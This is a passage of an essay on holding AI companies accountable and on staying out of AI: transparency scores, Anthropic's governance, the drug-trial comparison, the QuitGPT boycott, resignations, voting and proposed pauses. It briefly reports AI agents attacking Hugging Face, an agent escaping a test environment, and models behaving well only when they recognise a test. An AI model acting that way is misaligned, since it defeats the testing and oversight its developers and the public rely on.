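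The fall from 58 to 40 exaggerates the change. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) says that the researchers made several indicators harder and scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney. Still, most of the companies scored in both years did worse. OpenAI lost 14 points, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Some stopped publishing certain information. AI21 Labs, which otherwise scored well, disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it used for training, but did not in 2025.

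Companies disclose least about a few subjects, including training data and computing power. They also disclose little about how people use their models and what effects this has. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported results on. A model trained on the test questions may score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle of the index. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a high one. If they are right, the index can shame the lowest-ranked companies into disclosing a little more, but only laws will get the rest to disclose much more.

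A high score means that a company is open about its practices, whether or not anyone can explain what its model does. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only 30 on the index, although they let anyone download the weights of their flagship models, which are all an interpretability researcher needs to start work. A researcher can study every activation in such a model without knowing what text it was trained on or what problems the company found before release.

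### Who controls Anthropic?

Even finding out who is in charge of an AI company can be hard. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, and securities law required it to describe how it is governed. Fortune explained the arrangement that month in an article on the company's dual-class share structure.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of Anthropic's board. Its trustees may not directly hold shares in the company, so they have no obvious reason to put profit first. In almost all other votes, a single share carries 50.1% of the vote, and the seven co-founders hold it through their own company. The other shareholders cannot outvote that company, however many shares they buy.

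The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their own equity, and they can do so without losing their voting majority. If they owned 10% of the company between them, for example, they would be left with 2% of its value and 50.1% of the votes. If the seven founders settle their own disagreements by majority, four of them could decide almost any question that goes to shareholders.

Suppose Anthropic has a profitable model that may be dangerous, and the directors chosen by the trust want to withdraw it while the founders want to keep selling it. Formally, the board outranks the managers, and the trust chooses most of the board. But the board gets nearly all its information about the model from managers, some of whom are founders. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended. The founders' power ends if fewer than three of them remain in their holding company for 90 days. An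 outsider who has read these rules can tell who has which vote, but can only guess who would give way.

In List and Pettit's example of a three-member board, everyone could see the procedure, but there was still no agreed reason behind the decision. Anthropic's structure adds the problem that different people control different decisions, which is not unusual. For example, California sued the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and "Does 1–100", a standard placeholder for people or firms whose part in the events the state doesn't yet know.

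Anthropic's filing also shows what a strong disclosure law can achieve. Investors can sue a company over false statements in such a filing, so companies write it carefully and include facts they would rather not advertise. Curi reports, for instance, that Anthropic warned that the FTC's investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. No comparable document exists for people who are affected by the company's products but will never own its shares.

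### The comparison with medicines

Perhaps regulators can do without most of this and just check whether AI systems work. Medicine is the usual example. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and nobody knew how it relieved pain until John Vane and his colleagues worked it out in 1971. Regulators still approve drugs whose action is unclear if trials show that they are effective and reasonably safe.

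This works partly because a drug is a stable product. The tablet in the pharmacy contains the same molecule as the tablet in the trial, and the manufacturer tests each batch to make sure. Trial researchers also assign patients at random to the drug or a placebo, so a difference between the groups is probably due to the drug. Regulators then approve the drug for particular conditions at particular doses, which keeps later use fairly close to what the trials covered.

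Even so, trials miss a lot. If 3,000 people take a drug and none has a certain side effect, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. At that rate, the drug would harm 1,000 people in a million. Regulators therefore keep monitoring drugs after approval. In the United States, manufacturers have 15 days to report serious and unexpected reactions, and doctors and patients can report directly to the regulator.

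Even in medicine, people who understand how a drug works can sometimes foresee harm years before it shows up in patients. The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a long trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Monitoring and further trials caught the problem, but only after millions of people had taken the drug. Some pharmacologists had suspected it from the start, because the way the drug worked suggested that it might encourage blood clots.

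Some AI systems fit the medical model well. By 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, mostly for reading scans. Each device does one job, and researchers can compare its results with what doctors later find. The bank could test its model in much the same way by freezing one version, assigning applications at random to the model or to loan officers, and comparing the two groups' repayment rates.

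The approach used for drug trials suits general-purpose agents much less well. Companies replace their models within months, and the same model may behave differently when it has new instructions, new tools or a thousand copies of itself to interact with. People use it for purposes that no trial covered, and the model may recognise that it is being tested. Many people also search for the one prompt in 100,000 that gets round a model's safeguards, whereas nobody looks for the one patient in 100,000 who will react badly to a drug. Anyone who finds such a prompt can share it with everyone else.

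Monitoring is weaker too. A patient who gets ill after taking a tablet can tell a doctor without the manufacturer's permission. When an agent misbehaves inside a company's own tests, usually only the company can notice. Outsiders learned of the attack on Hugging Face because Hugging Face was a separate company with its own records. Although a manufacturer can take a drug off the market, nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights.

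Marwala has a different objection. In the essay for UNU, he argues that even the statistically best decision can be unjust when nobody can explain it, challenge it or take responsibility for it. CK's case supports him. A trial might have shown that Dun & Bradstreet's scores predicted unpaid bills very well on average, but it couldn't have explained why CK in particular was refused a phone contract, which is what she wanted to know. Marwala concludes that regulators should examine how decisions are made as well as how they turn out.

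Much of how a decision gets made lies outside the model. Without any interpretability research, a regulator can find out what data a company used, which tests it ran, who read the results and who approved the release. The regulator needs to look at activations mainly when a model may be behaving well only because it has recognised a test, and the tools for that are still unreliable. Meanwhile, an inspector can check simpler things without understanding the model, such as whether the computer it runs on is connected to the internet.

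## Whether staying out is a workable strategy

Someone who can't inspect an AI model or the company behind it may decide to avoid both. There are at least five ways to stay out, and people choose them for different reasons.

| Form of non-participation | Usual aim | It works if |
|---|---|---|
| Not using AI | Self-protection, sometimes clean hands | the person avoids the harm, or has no part in it |
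| Not working on AI | Clean hands | the person contributes nothing to it |
| Boycotting a company | Pressure | the company changes what it does |
| Abstaining from political decisions about AI | Avoiding a bad vote | the result is better without that vote |
| A collective halt by companies or states | Stopping development | nobody builds the system |

The same act can succeed by one of these standards and fail by another. An engineer who resigns from an AI company to avoid complicity in its work succeeds immediately, but the resignation does almost nothing to stop the company's models once somebody else takes the job.

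### Living without AI

Many people who don't use AI aren't protesting against it. About half of the Americans in Pew's June survey never used chatbots. In another Pew survey, published in February 2025, workers who didn't use chatbots at work most often said it was because they had no use for them there.

People who want to avoid AI can't avoid it completely. Stacker's *Is it actually possible to boycott AI in 2026?* (2026) points out that they can cancel ChatGPT and delete AI apps, but AI also runs inside search engines, email, banking, maps and phones. In late 2024, Gallup asked Americans about six kinds of product that use AI, such as navigation and weather apps. Nearly everyone had used at least one in the past week, and most didn't realise they were using AI.

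Someone who worries about invented answers or one-sided persuasion can still avoid most of both by giving up only chatbots, even if they keep using a weather app that uses AI. They may not lose much understanding of AI either, since daily users in the Rutgers survey knew hardly more about it than anyone else.

But staying out protects people only from their own use of AI. The credit agency scored CK, the woman who was refused a phone contract in Austria, with a system she hadn't chosen to use. The bank can use its model to turn down an applicant who has never opened a chatbot, and an agent that breaks into a company can take that applicant's records along with everyone else's.

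### Exit, voice and the ChatGPT boycott

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation gets worse, people can leave, which he called *exit*, or stay and complain, which he called *voice*. He had noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though lorries competed with them. The customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained loudest, had switched to lorries. Losing their money put little pressure on the railway because the state covered its losses.

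So exit can weaken voice, although a believable threat to leave can also make a complaint more effective. A boycott tries to use both, since customers leave and also say what would bring them back. Hirschman also pointed out that nobody can fully exit from some things. Parents who move their child to a private school still live among people educated in public schools. Similarly, a person who quits AI still lives in a society affected by it.

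The largest AI boycott of 2026 began with a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. In February, the Pentagon demanded unrestricted access to Anthropic's Claude models and threatened to label the company a supply chain risk if it refused. That label would end Anthropic's federal contracts and bar companies that work with the government from working with it, according to *Pathways to AGI* (2026). Anthropic refused, citing autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon. A campaign called QuitGPT then urged people to delete ChatGPT. By June, the campaign was also objecting to OpenAI's power and ambitions, according to *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026).

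QuitGPT claims on its website that 4 million people have joined. The market research firm Sensor Tower provides independent estimates, most of which are reported in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026).

| What happened to ChatGPT | Change |
|---|---|
| US uninstalls, Saturday 28 February | up 295% on the day before |
| One-star reviews, 28 February | up 775% on the day before |
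| US daily app users, 28 February | down 13% on the day before |
| US daily app users, compared with the previous week | down 2% |
| US website visits on 1 March, compared with the previous week | down 17% |
| Global daily app users, Monday 2 March | up 3% on the day before |
| Global monthly app users, May | passed 1 billion |

The large figures at the top are increases from a small base. If one user in a thousand normally deletes the app each day, a 295% increase raises that to about four in a thousand. The drops in weekend use are also hard to interpret, because many people use ChatGPT for work or school.

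By May the boycott barely showed in ChatGPT's user totals. *ChatGPT app hits 1 billion monthly active users in record time* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the app had gained about 380 million users in a year, an increase of 62%. Even if all 4 million boycotters are real, they amount to about 1% of that gain. Americans who installed Claude in the first quarter were spending only 5% less time on ChatGPT a month later (Reuters, 2026), so most of them seem to have added an app rather than switched.

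ChatGPT's share of the market for AI assistants fell from more than 50% at the start of the year to 46.4% at the end of May, according to *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half* (Pearl, 2026). Claude's monthly users grew by 640% in a year, though from a much smaller number. Other things happened in those months, including the arrival of advertisements in ChatGPT, so nobody can say how much of this the boycott caused. The boycott probably embarrassed OpenAI more than it damaged its business. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the Pentagon deal looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

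It also rewarded Anthropic. That was a success for people who wanted companies to refuse certain military work, because other companies could see that a refusal may attract customers. But replacing one chatbot with another achieved nothing for people who wanted less AI in the world.

### Clean hands

Refusing to take part can be right even if it changes nothing. In 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he turns the job down, it will go to someone who will pursue the research more eagerly. If only outcomes count, George should take the job. Williams thought this overlooked that George is responsible for his own actions in a way that he isn't for the other chemist's.

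One view is that an engineer who refuses to build AI avoids complicity in whatever it does later, even if somebody else builds it. This seems right, since most people wouldn't rob a house just because another burglar was on the way. But it applies only if the work is wrong, and many engineers refuse because they can't tell whether it is. The view also gives them no reason to think that refusing makes anyone safer.

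Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon resembled George's situation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) says OpenAI's deal would "effectively replace" Anthropic in classified settings. Anthropic kept its models out of uses it objected to, but the Pentagon still got a model from OpenAI.

### How much work disappears when someone refuses

A simple model shows what refusal does to the total. Suppose a group does a share *s* of all the work on advanced AI and then stops, and others take up a fraction *r* of what it drops. Total work falls by

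*s*(1 − *r*).

If the group did 20% of the work and others take up 90% of that, the total work done falls by 2%, and a project that would have taken five years takes about five weeks longer. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured *r* for AI and the model treats all work as interchangeable. The model still helps show how much the delay depends on *r*.

| Fraction taken up by others (*r*) | Change in total work if *s* = 20% | How others respond |
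|---|---|---|
| 110% | rises by 2% | They more than make up for the loss |
| 90% | falls by 2% | They make up for nearly all of it |
| 50% | falls by 10% | They make up for half |
| 0% | falls by 20% | They carry on as before |
| −50% | falls by 30% | They slow down too, with one rival fewer |

Anthropic's case for building the technology it warns about depends on a high *r*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that not building AI deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". He wants Anthropic to show that a careful company can succeed, so that others compete to be safe. If *r* is 90%, Anthropic's departure would barely slow AI development, and the world would lose a developer that tries to be careful.

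Critics reply that taking part speeds up the race because rivals work harder when Anthropic is competing with them, which would make *r* low or even negative. Pearl, for example, reports that Anthropic's success with business customers set off a "code red" at OpenAI in late 2025, but the *Wall Street Journal*'s headline at the time named Google as the threat. Anthropic's own history also counts against the critics' claim. Its founders left OpenAI and started a second company building the same kind of model, as would happen if *r* were above 100%.

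If *r* really is 90%, the critics' complaint is weak, because Anthropic's presence adds little to the speed. But Anthropic's argument also depends on the *r* for safety research. If other companies would do 90% of that work too, the world would lose little of it without Anthropic. The argument works only if *r* is high for making models more capable and low for making them safe.

That combination is possible. Customers and engineers can move to another company fairly easily, while few companies have put as much into interpretability as Anthropic. Still, the argument is weaker than it was. Amodei now thinks commercial competition can worsen the risks, AI is advancing too fast, and one company can take only the first step towards slowing it. If so, having a careful company among the leaders hasn't been enough to make AI development safe.

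### Resignations and strikes

One engineer among thousands has a tiny *s*, so resigning hardly affects the total even if nobody fills the job. Resigning may also remove a critic from the company, just as Hirschman's railway lost critics when its customers left. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that an Anthropic employee quit over safety days before Amodei's essay appeared. The timing doesn't show that the resignation influenced the essay.

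Resignations work better when they come with a specific public complaint. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, even though he risked losing shares that made up most of his family's wealth. After journalists reported on these agreements, OpenAI released former employees from them.

In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. The protest kept Google out of some military work for several years, but the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, and Google dropped its promise in 2025.

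Employees have much more power when nearly all of them act together. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman was back within five days. The board could not have replaced that many people quickly enough, so *s* was very high and *r* close to zero. But the employees weren't trying to slow AI down, and they had another employer to go to.

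In the Hollywood strikes of the same year, writers and actors used this power to limit AI. About 11,500 film and television writers stopped work for 148 days, and the actors' union struck for 118. Pay was a major issue, but the writers also won a rule that studios can't require them to use AI and must tell them when material they receive is AI-generated. The actors won rights to consent and payment when studios make digital copies of them.

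The strikes worked because the unions included most of the people the studios needed, and other writers were reluctant to replace them. The strikers also knew what they wanted protected. A writer can object to being paid less to rewrite a chatbot's script without knowing what a neuron in a language model responds to. But the contracts bind only the studios that signed them and don't stop an AI company from training a better model. The strikers went months without pay to get even these limited protections.

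### Leaving the vote to others

Voters often have little reason to study a policy, as Downs argued, and some philosophers think those who haven't studied it should stay home. In *The Ethics of Voting* (2011), Jason Brennan argues that citizens have no general duty to vote, but that those who do vote should have good reason to believe their choice will serve the common good. He compares bad voting to pollution. One car does almost no damage, but millions make the air unhealthy, and each driver should avoid contributing if it's easy. Bad voters should likewise abstain, since not voting is very easy.

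Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in 1996 that abstaining can make sense even for a voter who leans one way. They called the reason the *swing voter's curse*. Suppose an expert knows whether an AI bill is good, and a layperson thinks there is a 60% chance that it is. Both want the right result, and a coin toss settles ties.

If the layperson abstains, the expert alone decides, and the result is always right. If the layperson votes yes and the bill is good, the vote adds nothing, because the expert has also voted yes. If the bill is bad, the layperson's yes cancels the expert's no and a coin toss decides the result, so the layperson's vote makes a difference only when it is wrong.

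The usual objection is that abstaining leaves decisions to people with a stake in them. To include this objection in the same example, we can add a lobbyist who votes no whatever the bill contains.

| Who votes | If the bill is good (60%) | If the bill is bad (40%) | Chance of the right result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert only | passes | fails | 100% |
| Expert and layperson (yes) | passes | coin toss | 80% |
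| Expert and lobbyist (no) | coin toss | fails | 70% |
| All three | passes | fails | 100% |

Once the lobbyist votes, the layperson should vote yes, whatever they think of the bill, because that cancels the lobbyist's vote and lets the expert decide. Feddersen and Pesendorfer similarly found that in larger elections, some uninformed voters should vote to balance committed partisans while the rest abstain.

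This advice is harder to follow in AI politics. A voter has to know which outcome the interested side wants, and AI companies have funded both sides. The example also assumes that the expert wants what the layperson wants, which is less likely when the question depends partly on values. Someone who wants companies to pay for the harm their models do already has a good reason for their vote, and doesn't fit Brennan's description of a bad voter just because they can't explain how the models work.

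The case for abstaining is therefore strongest on narrow technical measures, where the people who still take part are better informed and want the same thing as those who abstain. It is weak on whether to regulate AI at all, because the people most likely to keep voting and lobbying include those who expect to profit.

### Stopping together

If every developer stopped, *s* would be 100% and nobody would be left to take up the work. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter to ask all AI laboratories to pause work on their most powerful systems for six months. The letter collected more than 30,000 signatures, but no major laboratory paused. Elon Musk, who signed it, launched an AI company that same year.

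In September 2026, the heads of the laboratories began to ask for something similar. Amodei's essay called for slower progress, mainly because AI was starting to build its successors and because agents had attacked Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet, and he thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them.

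Amodei's plan has three steps and doesn't propose halting training. Companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Anthropic has promised to do this on its own. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian states.

Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all expressed support. Heaven (2026), in *The AI industry has taken a doomer turn*, is suspicious of this sudden agreement between rivals. Heaven attributes the Hugging Face attack to badly trained models rather than overly clever ones, and thinks a slowdown would mostly give the laboratories time to fix their own problems. The companies could be motivated both by concern about safety and by wanting that time, but either way outsiders would need evidence that they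 had slowed down.

OpenAI made a more specific proposal in November. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested industry-wide limits based on *perplexity*, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = 2^(average surprise in bits)

If the average surprise is 3 bits, the perplexity is 8, so the model is about as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. A lower perplexity means the model predicts text better. Under the proposal, companies would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

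OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Greg Brockman published a week later, backs such limits but also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the company didn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its best models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, and that this had "a real competitive cost". The replacement model predicts this result for a company that stops alone, and OpenAI wants shared rules for that reason.

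On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed the idea and published the company's own figures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) describes serious drawbacks. Perplexity measures a model before post-training, so two models with the same perplexity can differ greatly in what they can do. A limit would also be easy to game, and it would push companies to put more effort into post-training, which improves models in ways the measure wouldn't capture.

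Limiting computing power has a similar difficulty. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want to restrict how much computing power companies use to make models more capable. A company could evade this limit by relabelling that work as safety research or product development. They note that the definition of capabilities work that is hardest to evade would count everything an AI company does, but this would restrict safety research too. They propose a narrower definition that leans towards counting doubtful cases.

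Any of these limits would require outsiders to see information that only the companies have now. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of a company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic has released its own figures and plans to let outside evaluators monitor them. Checking these numbers doesn't require explaining a model's activations, so a slowdown is easier to verify than a claim that a model is safe.

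The most ambitious American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause work on other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Under the act, individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". The United States would also seek agreements with other countries and use export controls to prevent anyone else from building superintelligent AI.

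A court might decide that the definition covers some models already on sale, because it includes systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of subjects. Supporters of a halt don't necessarily want to lose those models. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* favours stopping short of superintelligence but would keep controllable "Tool AI" for medicine and science. It concedes that some cures would take longer, but argues that people can always build superintelligence later, whereas they may not be able to undo it. The delay could mean deaths like that of Amodei's father, who died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

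Some of the bill's supporters work at AI companies. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind. According to Constantin, 1,134 staff at AI companies had joined an earlier call in July. These people are speaking out without quitting. By Williams's standard their hands may not be clean, but they can speak with knowledge that outsiders don't have.

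The bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, but a lasting halt would probably need a law like it. Competitors who agree to produce less may break antitrust law, and Amodei says that parts of his plan will need government support for legal reasons. Only governments can make treaties with each other or force an unwilling company to join a halt. A halt that left out one large developer could also fail as the replacement model describes, with customers, engineers and chips moving to that developer.

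People who want to stop AI can't stay out of politics unless they are content to rely on others to win the vote. They can still delete AI apps and turn down AI jobs, but a halt would need legislators to pass it, inspectors to check compliance, and voters to keep supporting it even when it delays a medicine or reports suggest that another country is getting ahead.
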